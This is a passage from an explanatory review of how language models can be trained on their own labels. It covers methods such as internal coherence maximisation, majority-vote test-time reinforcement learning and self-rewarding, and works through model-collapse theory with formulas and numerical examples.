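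The main experiments used Llama 3.1 models on three tasks: checking solutions to school maths problems (GSM8K), spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses (Alpaca). A fourth task was to identify which of two blog posts a man had written. Wen and colleagues chose this task because models do it much better than people, who were right about 60 per cent of the time. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, after training on labels from different sources.

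| Task | Reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Labels from ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 (correct labels) | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 (correct labels) | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 (one human label per pair) | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Author's gender | 80.5 (correct labels) | 77.0 | 79.7 |

Without any training or examples, the Llama models did little better than chance on the first three tasks. Wen and colleagues found the method's results suspiciously good, so they removed the correct labels from the data files and ran it again. One of them also reproduced the findings with a different model and separate code.

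Wen and colleagues also tested whether the models would have learned equally well from any labels as accurate as ICM's. They randomly corrupted correct labels until the accuracy matched. ICM's labels gave clearly better results, and the researchers suspect this is because they fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the mistakes in ICM's labels probably fit that understanding too, and would not average out as random errors do.

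For a larger test, Wen and colleagues trained a chat assistant from the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet. They used a faster variant of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on those labels, and then trained the assistant against the reward model with reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant the same way with high-quality human labels, and scored both using Anthropic's production reward model for Claude 4 Opus. Their average scores were level, with the ICM assistant ahead on chat and safety and behind on maths and code.

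The reward models differed more. With 5,000 examples each, the Sonnet reward model trained on human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained on ICM's labels. On two hard test sets, the model trained on human labels reached 66 per cent, while most of the others were close to guessing. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, the reward model trained on ICM's labels was slightly more accurate. In the first version of the paper, which used smaller Claude models, Wen and colleagues had reported a larger advantage for ICM, with 75.0 per cent accuracy against 72.2 for the human-supervised reward model. They still expect label-free methods to overtake human labels once models are far better than people at the tasks, though the comparison between Haiku and Sonnet does not yet show such a trend.

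Even this method needs people to write the task description and the logical rule. Wen and colleagues add that people would also have to check whether the model interprets a written principle as intended.

### Why a coherent set of labels might be accurate

Qiu and colleagues try to explain why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability. The joint probability is the probability of the first answer, times that of the second given the first, and so on.

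In their example, 30 per cent of people use mayonnaise for both burgers and fries. The rest put mustard or something else on the burger and ketchup or something else on the fries, with 17.5 per cent choosing each of the four combinations. Mayonnaise is not the most probable answer for burgers alone, because 35 per cent of people use mustard, or for fries alone, because 35 per cent use ketchup. But mayonnaise for both is the most probable pair. A search for coherence can therefore find answers that a model would miss if it took the most probable answer to each question separately.

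ICM uses a slightly different measure, mutual predictability, which conditions each answer on all the others. This matters for circularity because two answers can then support each other. Suppose only 1 per cent of people used mayonnaise for both, and nobody used it for just one. Each mayonnaise answer would still make the other certain, so the pair would get a perfect score for mutual predictability, even though its joint probability would be only 0.01, compared with almost 0.25 for each of the other pairs. Qiu and colleagues point to a parallel dispute in philosophy over reflective equilibrium, the process of adjusting principles and particular judgements until they fit. Some philosophers worry that such mutual support is circular.

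Coherence also has a connection to accuracy that Qiu and colleagues can prove. A coherent set of answers is one that takes few bits to describe, given the pretrained model. Let L be that number of bits, and let N be the number of randomly chosen questions for which someone has supplied correct labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy of the answers on all questions differs from their accuracy on those N questions by at most

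√[(2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

If L = 100, N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. With 100 labelled questions the formula gives more than 1, which is no limit, and with none it is undefined. The guarantee is strongest when the pretrained model is as close as possible to the source of the true answers. Qiu and colleagues have a conjecture for the case with no labels, but no proof. They also report that pushing too hard for coherence made their search settle on a narrow set of answers too early, so they recommend moderate pressure and stopping early.

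### When the most coherent concept is the wrong one

Wen and colleagues designed one task to make ICM fail. They imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't involve the sun. They describe this person's preference as a concept that is not "salient" to the model. Training can bring out only what is already in the model. For the same reason, they were not surprised that human labels did better in maths.

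The method can also fail because labeling every claim "true" earns a high score, since each label is then easy to predict from the rest. The logical rule blocks this solution. When Wen and colleagues removed the rule, the search almost always ended with every claim labeled "true" on the Alpaca task, but rarely did on TruthfulQA.

A more worrying case is when the model finds a coherent concept that is not the intended one. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for this with a range of label-free methods in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Instead of ICM, they used bootstrapped prompting, which takes less compute and uses the labels from one pass as examples in the prompt for the next. Earlier work had found its labels about as accurate as ICM's.

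In one test, the model had to pick the correct one of two maths solutions after the experimenters had added a remark that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation or a change of tense had much less effect, probably because these features are less prominent to the model. Another test used politicians' and commentators' claims from a fact-checking website. Even when the prompt called for factual accuracy, the labels from nearly all methods, including bootstrapped prompting, matched political leaning better than they matched the facts. This result illustrates the old objection to coherence, since the labels agreed with one another because they tracked a real pattern other than factual accuracy.

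The results were mixed. On a set of online comments, most methods detected toxicity instead of sexual content, the intended target, but bootstrapped prompting was an exception. Some methods also worked well on maths even when every solution in the training data was wrong. They did poorly at telling malicious computer commands from safe ones when almost all the training examples were safe, as is common in security work. On a mixture of maths and political opinions, every method was about as confident about the opinions, which have no agreed answer, as about the maths.

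Canavan and colleagues detected these failures because they had correct labels for testing. Label-free methods are most useful where no such labels exist, and the same failures could go unnoticed there.

### Majority votes as rewards

ICM compares labels across many questions, while *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses agreement among many answers to the same question. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model trains on the questions it will be tested on, without seeing the solutions. It writes 64 answers to each question, and the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label. Answers that match it earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. The model trains on these rewards and then generates new answers for another vote.

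In the main result, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition maths problems, rose from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent. Its accuracy also rose on MATH-500, a broader set, from 46.7 to 83.4 per cent, but fell slightly on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 29.1 to 27.7 per cent. Models trained on one benchmark also improved on others.

Training can make a model more accurate than its initial majority vote, even though the first round rewards only agreement with that vote. With a smaller Qwen model on another maths competition set, single answers after training were more than 20 points more accurate than the initial vote among 16 answers. If learning on one question didn't affect the others, training would mostly reinforce the answer that was already winning. The extra gain therefore probably comes from the model applying what it learns on some questions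 to others, which in turn makes later votes more accurate.

Zuo and colleagues also explain why wrong pseudo-labels did less damage than expected. Early in training on AIME, the vote was right only 37 per cent of the time, but 92 per cent of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so varied that the most common answer made up only about a sixth of the total. Most wrong answers therefore differed from the pseudo-label and correctly earned 0, even when the pseudo-label was also wrong. They call this a "lucky hit". The high reward accuracy is less reassuring than it seems, because whenever the pseudo-label is wrong, every answer that earns a 1 is also wrong.

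The size of the gains should be treated with some caution. Wen and colleagues point out that even random rewards can raise Qwen models' benchmark scores, because of leaked test data. Leaked data cannot explain all the gains, because Llama 3.1 8B also improved on MATH-500, from 48.6 to 63.7 per cent. Some of the gain may have come from shorter answers. Answers were cut off at 3,072 tokens, and one Qwen model's answers to the easiest MATH-500 problems shrank from about 2,300 tokens to about 620, so more of them may have finished before the limit.

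The method worked less well where the model was weaker to begin with. The smaller Qwen model gained 45 points on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels but only 17 on the hardest. Mistral-Nemo, which started at 0.8 per cent on AIME, ended at zero. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that on complex problems the most common answer can reflect a systematic error. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the wrong answer then earns the reward and its share of the vote grows from round to round.

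### A guarantee for models that reward their own probabilities

According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the field has lacked a formal account of when such self-made labels are reliable. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee that covers many rounds of a related loop. They reward each answer with its log-probability under the current model, whereas Huang and colleagues' analysis uses the log-probability under a fixed model. This is simpler than Yuan and colleagues' method, which prompts a model to score answers.

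In each round, the current model writes two answers to each of n prompts, and a DPO-style loss trains the next model to reflect the difference between their rewards. The reference model in each round is the current model. If the training fits perfectly, the next model is

p_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ p_t(y|x)^(1 + 1/β)

so each round raises all the probabilities to the same power and rescales them. Take again a prompt with two answers, A at 0.6 and B at 0.4, and β = 2. The probability of A rises to 0.65, 0.71, 0.80, 0.89 and 0.96 over five rounds. With a fixed reference model it levelled off at 0.69. Here the reference moves along with the model, so nothing holds the process back. Raising probabilities to a power also never changes their order, so an answer that starts on top stays on top.

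Fu and colleagues measure how unsure a model is by its condition number, κ, which is the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. If the most likely answer always has a probability of 0.5, κ is 2. κ can be very large for long answers. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 steps, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003, and κ is about 38,000.

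Their first theorem concerns a single round. Let κ₀ be the condition number of the starting model and |Π| the number of models that training could choose from. There are hard cases in which, whatever the algorithm, the new model gives its own top answer a probability of 1/2 or less on a share of prompts of at least roughly

√(κ₀ · log|Π| / n)

One round can therefore fail badly if the starting model is very unsure and the sample is small. The threshold of 1/2 matters because greedy decoding always finds the most probable answer when that answer has a probability above 1/2. Below the threshold, it can miss. Suppose a model starts an answer with "yes" 60 per cent of the time and "no" 40 per cent, and has two equally likely ways to continue after "yes" but only one after "no". The most probable full answer then begins with "no" and has a probability of 0.4, but greedy decoding begins with "yes"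 and ends with an answer that has a probability of 0.3.

The main theorem covers T rounds. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the probability that the final model gives its own top answer a probability of 1 − δ or less, for a randomly drawn prompt, is at most

(1 / (γδ√n)) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

The bound rests on three main assumptions.

- Minimum confidence: in every round and for every prompt, the top answer has a probability of at least c.
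- Margin: in every round and for every prompt, the logarithm of the top answer's probability exceeds that of the runner-up by at least γ.
- Realisability: the set of available models contains the exact solution to the training objective.

The first term in the brackets remains however long training lasts. The second term carries the influence of the starting model and shrinks exponentially with T, because each round multiplies the gap between the condition number κ and a limiting value by about 1/(1 + √(nc)). With n = 10,000 and c = 0.01, the gap shrinks to about one-eleventh of its size every round. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor start.

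The definitions support a much weaker conclusion. The minimum confidence c covers every round, including round 0, before any training. So κ₀ cannot exceed 1/c, and the term that fades is never larger than the term that stays. Extra rounds can therefore at most halve the bound. With n and c as above, κ₀ = 50, and γ and δ both 0.5, the bound without constants and logarithms is 0.68 after one round and 0.49 after two, and never falls below 0.40. If the starting model is very unsure on even one prompt, c is small, which makes the term that stays larger.

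The success criterion is narrower than the title suggests. The theorem guarantees that the final model will probably give a high probability to its own top answer, but the bound does not depend on whether that answer is right. A model that answered "7" to every question with complete certainty would have a condition number of 1, the best possible value, and would meet the criterion. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds do not aim at any external preference, yet they also describe the result as a safeguard against collapse. The result protects against a model staying unsure, but a model could still become certain of wrong answers.

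Sharpening can raise or lower accuracy under the same guarantee, depending on how often the model's most probable answers were right at the start. Suppose every prompt has two possible answers, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the more probable one is right on 70 per cent of prompts. A randomly sampled answer is then right 54 per cent of the time, and perfect sharpening raises this to 70 per cent. If the more probable answer is right on only 30 per cent of prompts, perfect sharpening lowers accuracy from 46 per cent to 30 per cent.

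## The view that outside information must keep entering

The first two views allow outside information to stop entering, either after the seed or after pretraining. A third view holds that it must keep entering, because every model learns its training data imperfectly. A model trained on another model's output inherits its errors and adds new ones. The main evidence comes from generative models trained repeatedly on text or images made by earlier models.

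### Refitting a normal distribution

The effect appears even in a model with only two parameters. Suppose we draw 100 samples from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and fit a normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood. The fitted mean is the average of the samples, and the fitted variance is their average squared distance from that mean. We then draw 100 new samples from the fitted distribution, throw the old ones away, fit again, and so on.

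Samples lie slightly closer to their own average than to the mean of the distribution they came from, so the fitted variance tends to be too small. With n samples, its expected value is (n − 1)/n times the variance of that distribution, or 0.99 times for 100 samples. After t rounds, the expected variance is 0.99ᵗ times the original, which is 90% of it after 10 rounds and 37% after 100.

Most chains lose more variance than this, because a few chains with large variances raise the average. The median variance after 100 rounds is about 0.13. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n, the usual correction, keeps the expected variance at 1 in every round, but the median still falls to about 0.36 after 100 rounds and keeps falling towards zero. Sampling noise is therefore enough to cause the decline, even when the variance estimate is unbiased.

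With maximum likelihood, the fitted mean also drifts. After 100 rounds, its expected squared distance from the true mean is 0.63, equal to the variance lost. The last model is usually too narrow and centred in the wrong place, and neither fault can be detected from its output alone.

Shumailov and colleagues (2024) described a similar decline in larger generative models and called it model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists three sources of error that build up over the rounds: samples are finite, a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may not find the best model available. Only the first applies to the normal distribution.

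Xie and Hu also describe what eventually happens when each language model is trained only on its predecessor's output. All the probability ends up on a single outcome, and each outcome's chance of being that one equals its original probability. An answer that starts with a probability of 0.6 therefore has a 40 per cent chance of disappearing, whereas sharpening always favours the answer that is already most probable.

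Larger samples slow the process down. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier theoretical work that treats the fitted parameters as a random walk whose steps shrink as the sample grows. The sample size must grow faster than the number of rounds to keep the walk from straying ever further. For example, if only the mean needs fitting and round t uses 100t² samples, the squared errors add up in proportion to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., which never exceeds 1.65. With 100 samples in every round, they add up in proportion to 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., which has no limit.

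### Keeping old data and adding new data

Much of the damage in this example comes from throwing away the old samples. Suppose instead that each round adds 100 samples from the latest model to a growing pool and fits the next model to the whole pool. In round t, the new batch is 1/t of the pool, and the expected variance shrinks to 1 − 1/(100t²) of its previous value, which is 0.99 in the first round and 0.9999 in the tenth.

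Another remedy is to keep using 100 samples each round but draw ten of them from the true distribution. The table gives the expected fitted variance under each policy when the first round uses 100 real samples and the true variance is 1.

| Later rounds train on | Real share in round 100 | After 10 rounds | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 samples from the latest model | 0% | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
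| 90 from the latest model, 10 fresh real ones | 10% | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All earlier samples and 100 from the latest model | 1% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) showed the same contrast for linear regression. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) summarises their result as test error that grows linearly when each round replaces the data, but stays below a fixed limit when the data accumulate. The result assumes that each round has more examples than the model has dimensions. With accumulated data, the error stays bounded because, as with the mean of a normal distribution, noise in batch t moves the pooled estimate only 1/t as far as it would move an estimate based on that batch alone. The squared errors therefore again add up as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ....

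Accumulation weakens the third view, because keeping the original data can be enough to keep a loop stable even though no outside information enters after the first round. But the pooled estimate here never becomes more accurate, on average, than the first one, which is what one would expect from the data-processing inequality.

Accumulation does not always work, either. Zhang and Chen cite Barzilai and Shamir (2025), who show that it prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions. Zhang and Chen's own results on labels include a case where accumulation preserves a gap in the original data.

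In the error recursion, a fixed share α of fresh, correct labels makes g equal to 1 − α, so the error settles at d/α instead of continuing to grow. If a tenth of the labels are fresh and d = 0.02, the error settles at 0.20. Halving the share of fresh labels doubles this final error. Keeping the error at its starting value of 0.10 would require either making a fifth of the labels fresh or halving the new error added each round. Human labels also contain mistakes, so in practice the final error would be somewhat higher.

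### What a fixed share of fresh data leaves behind

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Developers usually stop slightly before the end, because the calculation becomes unstable there, so a little noise remains in the images. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) gives a more detailed account of where such a loop settles when these images go back into the training data.

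Let U(s) stand for the operation that blurs a distribution by an amount s, and let s₀ be the blur from stopping early. If a share α of each round's training data is fresh, and training is otherwise perfect, the models follow

p(t+1) = U(s₀)[α·p(data) + (1 − α)·p(t)]

Khelifa and colleagues prove that this process converges to a single distribution,

p(∞) = α·U(s₀)[p(data)] + α(1 − α)·U(2s₀)[p(data)] + α(1 − α)²·U(3s₀)[p(data)] + ...

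The limit is a mixture of copies of the real data with different amounts of blur. If the fresh share α is 10 per cent, the first copy has a weight of 10 per cent and has been blurred once, the second has a weight of 9 per cent and has been blurred twice, and so on. The average number of passes is 1/α, which is ten here, so the average blur is s₀/α. This has the same form as d/α in the error recursion.

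Convergence is fairly quick. Each round multiplies the upper bound on the remaining distance by √(1 − α)·e^(−s₀/2). If s₀ is small and α is 0.1, this factor is about 0.95, and the bound falls to a tenth of its original value after about 44 rounds. The final distribution approaches pure Gaussian noise as α approaches 0, while only the blur from a single round remains as α approaches 1.

Fine detail degrades most. For example, suppose the data form two equal clusters, centred at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. With s₀ = 0.05, a copy shows two peaks for up to 11 passes and a single peak after that. At α = 0.1, copies with a single peak make up about 31 per cent of the final mixture. Khelifa and colleagues also show that the build-up disappears if developers reduce s₀ towards zero over successive rounds, at least when nothing else goes wrong. Reducing the new error in each round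 can therefore partly replace fresh data.

Rare categories are also vulnerable because a small sample contains few examples of them. In a training set of 128 examples, a category that makes up 5 per cent would have about six. If each model reproduced its training set perfectly apart from sampling noise, and no fresh data came in, the category would have roughly a one in five chance of vanishing within six rounds. After that, only outside data could bring it back, though even a small supply of real data could be enough.

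In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) tried to forecast such losses without running whole chains. Each round used 128 examples, a mixture of fresh real data and the previous model's output, and they added noise to some of that output. They counted a chain as failed if, after six rounds, the model gave the core of the rare category less than half its proper share.

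To make the forecast, the researchers first trained separate models for a single round on data sets with different numbers of rare examples and measured how often each model generated the rare category. They then calculated the probability of every possible number of rare examples in the next training set and repeated the calculation for six rounds. For nine of the ten types of model they tested on two-dimensional data, the predicted risk of failure was off by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. For the tenth, the error was 16.4 points because the model's behaviour changed over the rounds. A measurement from one round is therefore a useful guide to later rounds only if the model keeps responding to its data in the same way.

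In an experiment with small pictures of clothing, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags after six rounds, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 per cent of their proper share. Noise had scattered the typical bags while moving other images into the "bag" category, so counting bags alone would not have revealed the loss.

### Recycled texts and recycled labels

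In all these examples, the model produces the entire next data set. In many pipelines, it produces only part of it. A developer may keep a stock of real questions or documents and use a model only to label them. Majority-vote training on a fixed set of questions uses model-generated answers and labels, while in Yuan and colleagues' loop, models also write new prompts.

When the inputs are real, their variety cannot shrink, but the rule that connects them to labels can still drift. Sampling noise can also be avoided, by having the model output its best estimate or its full probabilities instead of a random draw. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) describes a case where a linear model labels more real inputs than it has dimensions, without adding noise. The next model fits those labels exactly and is identical to the first, so further rounds change nothing.

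The outcome is different when there are fewer inputs than dimensions. Wu and colleagues start with a model trained on noisy labels. In each later round, the current model labels a fresh set of inputs, and the next model is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that fit the labels. A set of n inputs covers only n directions in the space of possible models. The new model keeps what the previous model had learned along those directions and loses the rest.

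Forgetting can be useful at first. Errors from noise in the original labels spread over all directions, so each round removes a good part of them. If the true rule lies along a direction in which the inputs vary strongly, most of it survives. The next table applies their formulas to an example with twice as many dimensions as inputs. The true rule lies along one direction, where the inputs have 25 times as much variance as in any other, and the label noise has variance 4.

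| Round | Error from forgetting the rule | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 4.04 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 3.07 | 0.04 | 3.11 |
| 20 | 7.87 | 0.02 | 7.89 |

The model performs best after three rounds, and from round 13 it is worse than at the start. If training continued, its error would approach 25, the error of a model that always predicts zero. A short experiment can therefore find real gains from a loop that would harm the model if it ran longer. This may explain some of the disagreement over self-training, though language models are very different from this one. Wu and colleagues also derive a way to estimate the best stopping point from the data. When the inputs vary equally in all directions, the error curve is not U-shaped, because signal and noise fade at the same rate.

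### When recycled labels lose part of the rule

Zhang and Chen look at an earlier step, choosing which variables a model may use. In genetics, for instance, a data set may contain thousands of measurements for a few dozen samples. Statisticians often screen the variables first, keeping those most strongly related to the outcome. If the labels come from a chain of models, the screening keeps the variables most strongly related to the latest model's labels, which may differ from those related to the true outcome.

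In the theoretical set-up, the first labeller knows the true rule exactly. Each later labeller learns from r real inputs with p variables, where r is smaller than p. If the variables are uncorrelated, the average strength of the true signal is multiplied by r/p each round. With half as many inputs as variables, about 3 per cent of it remains after five rounds. The relevant variables still rank highest on average, but sampling noise soon hides the difference.

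After many rounds without labelling noise, the screening is no better than choosing variables at random. If three of 1,000 variables are relevant and the procedure keeps 100, it has about a one in 1,000 chance of keeping all three. When variables are correlated, irrelevant ones can rank above relevant ones, and a larger screening sample then only reinforces the wrong ranking. Using true labels at a later stage does not fix this, because the final model cannot use variables that the screening has removed.

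Zhang and Chen test both remedies. If a fixed share α of the labels are real, the average gap between relevant and irrelevant variables settles at α times its original size instead of falling to zero. Because the sample does not grow, that gap may still be too small to detect.

Accumulation provides a growing sample, but it depends heavily on the first real batch. If that batch has fewer examples than there are variables, it leaves part of the rule undetermined. Every later batch is labelled by models that never learned the missing part, so adding more batches doesn't supply it. Accumulation then works only if the part the models did learn still ranks the relevant variables highest and the pool is large enough to reveal that ranking.

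They also ran the procedures on a data set of 71 samples, each with 4,088 gene-expression measurements, using three screening methods and 100 random splits into training and test data. When each round replaced the labels, all three methods drifted away from the variables that real labels would have selected. Keeping half the labels real reduced this drift. Accumulation gave the lowest final prediction error for all three methods, though one still chose variables less reliably than the other two.

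Something similar could happen in preference training, although it has no explicit screening step. If a judge stops responding to a feature of good answers, such as an honest statement of uncertainty, its labels no longer carry information about that feature. A successor trained only on those labels could not recover that information.

### How real inputs can improve the labels

Labels made by earlier models do not always get worse. Takahashi (2026), in *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers*, analyses a classifier for points that form two clouds in a high-dimensional space, one for each class. The classifier first trains on points with true labels. In each later round, the current classifier labels a new batch of real points, and the next classifier trains only on these pseudo-labels.

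When the classes are equally common and there are many rounds, the final classifier is almost as accurate as one trained on the same number of points with true labels. This requires small changes in each round and soft labels, which are probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. Many small updates can extract information from the new points while adding very little noise. When only a few rounds are possible, larger changes work better, and it helps to discard points the classifier is unsure about.

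The new points are themselves outside information, so the improvement is consistent with the data-processing inequality. Their positions show where the two clouds are, and the best boundary runs between them. The first classifier only has to be better than chance, so that the search starts in roughly the right direction. But the method relies on the classes matching the clouds. If the most visible division in the data were a different one, the same process might move the classifier towards that division, much as label-free methods found political leaning when Canavan and colleagues wanted factual accuracy.

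Unequal class sizes cause another problem. Over successive rounds, the classifier's weights get out of proportion to its bias term, which shifts the boundary towards one class or the other. Self-training still improves on the first classifier but falls well short of training with true labels. Takahashi nearly closes the gap by gradually changing soft labels into hard ones and keeping the first classifier's bias term, which preserves information from the original true labels.

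These results come from the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, although Takahashi finds its predictions agree well with simulations. He chose the settings that minimised the final classifier's error. In practice, a developer would need some true labels to measure that error.

### Whether the collapse results apply to real pipelines

A common reply to warnings about model collapse is that the theory does not match how developers train models. Many results assume that each round discards all earlier data and trains on unfiltered output from the latest model. Real pipelines keep old data, add new data and reject bad examples, sometimes with a verifier.

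Collapse is not inevitable, as the reply says. In the normal distribution example, a pool that is 99 per cent model-made can be almost harmless if it still contains the original sample. But these safeguards mostly work by keeping outside information or adding more of it. They are evidence that training on model-made data can succeed, but give little reason to think it can do so without outside information.

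An experiment with OLMo-2, a family of openly available language models, also supports this view. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (2026) reports several rounds of further pretraining on the models' own text, with different prompts and filters. Plain recursion improved neither text prediction nor performance on other tasks, regardless of model size. The paper attributes the successes of self-improvement elsewhere to human-designed pipelines that bring in outside knowledge. That explanation is plausible for text, but it does not account for all the results in the previous section. Majority-vote training raised accuracy even though the model was given no correct answers, probably by making better use of what the model had already learned.

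The subject of the fresh data also matters. A developer might add millions of new human-written documents every year but still take every harmlessness label from a model, as Bai and colleagues did in *Constitutional AI*. Fresh data would then make up a large share of the text but none of the harmlessness labels. New text may help a model understand what people mean by "harmful", but it does not directly correct a labelling model that applies the word badly.

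Old preference labels probably offer less protection than old samples do in the normal distribution example, where the target stays the same and the first sample always remains informative about it. A preference label compares two particular answers, and as the policy changes, it produces answers unlike any in the original comparisons. A label that ranks a correct short proof above an incorrect one is still true years later, but it may be of little help in judging which of two long and mostly correct proofs contains a subtle error. For such answers, keeping the seed data would not be enough, and someone or something outside the chain would have to supply new judgements.

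## Whether self-labelling corrects answers or only makes the model surer of them

If consistency can replace outside labels, training a model on its own labels should sometimes correct its answer to a question it usually gets wrong. But the training may only strengthen the answers the model already prefers if outside information has to keep coming in. Majority-vote rewards are a good test case because their effect is simple enough to work out for a single question.

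### What one round does to one question

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, start from the usual reward with a KL penalty of weight β, and use the current policy as the reference in each round. The reward is 1 for solutions that end in the majority answer and 0 for all others. By the formula for the best policy, training then multiplies the probability of every solution ending in the majority answer by e^(1/β) and rescales. If m is the total probability of the majority answer, its new value is

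m′ = m·e^(1/β) / (m·e^(1/β) + 1 − m)

The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

m′/(1 − m′) = e^(1/β) · m/(1 − m)

Each full round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor. With β = 1 that factor is 2.72, so a probability of 50 per cent becomes 73 per cent after one round and 88 per cent after two. After many rounds it approaches 100 per cent, whether or not the answer is right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already stated this limit, and He and colleagues add how fast the probability approaches it.

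In practice, each round takes only a small step towards the best policy. In the analysis by He and colleagues, a round therefore covers a fraction η of the distance from m to m′. When m is close to 1, each round multiplies the remaining gap, 1 − m, by 1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β)). With β = 1, this factor is 0.37 for full rounds and 0.94 for rounds that cover a tenth of the distance, so smaller steps lead to the same outcome more slowly.

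As stated, the theorem requires only that m rise in every round, but m could then level off at 0.8. The proof rules this out by assuming that the step size η never falls below some fixed positive value. The reference policy must also move along with the model. If a developer keeps the starting model as the reference throughout, the best policy multiplies the initial odds by e^(1/β) only once.

The most important assumption is that the majority answer never changes. He et al. argue that a large vote will nearly always pick the most probable answer, and that no other answer can overtake it while the probability of the chosen answer is rising. This is correct for a single question under the exact formula, because the probability of every other answer shrinks by the same factor. But a network uses the same weights for all questions, so training on one question can change the answers to others.

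To test the assumption, He and colleagues trained a model on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 answers in each vote. On each problem, the majority answer stayed the same throughout, and its share of the vote rose from between 7 and 15 per cent to at least 98.5 per cent after 50 steps. Because the model trained on each problem alone, no other problem could have influenced the result. The theorem therefore cannot settle whether self-labelling corrects answers in ordinary training, since a wrong majority answer can be corrected only if the majority changes.

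### An example with 100 questions

Suppose a test has 100 questions with two possible answers each. The model answers correctly with probability 0.7 on 60 questions and 0.3 on the other 40. Each vote is large enough to pick the more probable answer, and β = 1. The table shows the results, in percentages, if every round reaches the best policy and no question affects another.

| Full rounds | Accuracy on the 60 | Accuracy on the 40 | Mean accuracy | Chance of a correct answer in 8 tries, on the 40 |
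|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 | 54.0 | 94 |
| 1 | 86 | 14 | 57.3 | 69 |
| 2 | 95 | 5 | 58.9 | 36 |
| 3 | 98 | 2 | 59.6 | 16 |
| 5 | 99.7 | 0.3 | 59.9 | 2 |

Mean accuracy approaches 60 per cent, and the model settles on wrong answers to the other 40 questions. A majority vote would have scored 60 per cent before any training, so the model has gained no new information about the correct answers. It has only learned to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting. Training also makes the model less likely to produce correct answers to those 40 questions, which mean accuracy does not measure. Eight attempts at one of them would almost always have included a correct answer at the start, which a proof checker or a person could have picked out, but almost never do after five rounds.

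If most of the majority answers were wrong, mean accuracy would fall instead. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports that the share of wrong majority answers rises sharply with difficulty, so a fall is more likely on difficult material.

This theorem is compatible with that of Fu and colleagues, in which the influence of the starting model fades, because only the first model's confidence fades and its choice of answer stays. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 51 per cent passes 99 per cent after five full rounds of majority voting, and one that starts at 90 per cent does so after three. Soon nobody could tell from the probabilities which model had started out more confident. But if the first answer had started at 49 per cent, the other answer would have passed 99 per cent after five rounds. Fu and colleagues' update also keeps the answers in the same order of probability.

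### When two answers start close together

In practice, votes often use few samples. If two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the less probable one wins a vote among eight samples about 29 per cent of the time, with ties broken at random. A few such wins early in training could make it the more probable answer.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate how often the runner-up overtakes the model's initial leading answer when the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. They treat training as a race between the two leading answers. While the answers are close, sampling noise can push either one ahead, but a clear lead tends to grow. If each answer had its own parameter and training took small steps, the probability that the runner-up wins would be the probability that normally distributed noise exceeds the initial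 gap. That is 31 per cent if the gap is half the standard deviation of the noise, 16 per cent if it equals the standard deviation, and 2 per cent if it is twice the standard deviation. Training in steps a quarter of the size halves the noise, so the initial leader wins more often.

In a real network, training also changes the gap indirectly. Answers that are losing votes can pull down one leading answer more than the other, because they share more of the network's parameters with it. Hwang and colleagues estimated this effect before training three models on multiple-choice questions. They forecast the winning answers more accurately than a standard statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes. They counted a question as decided once an answer reached 95 per cent. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 decided questions later changed its answer.

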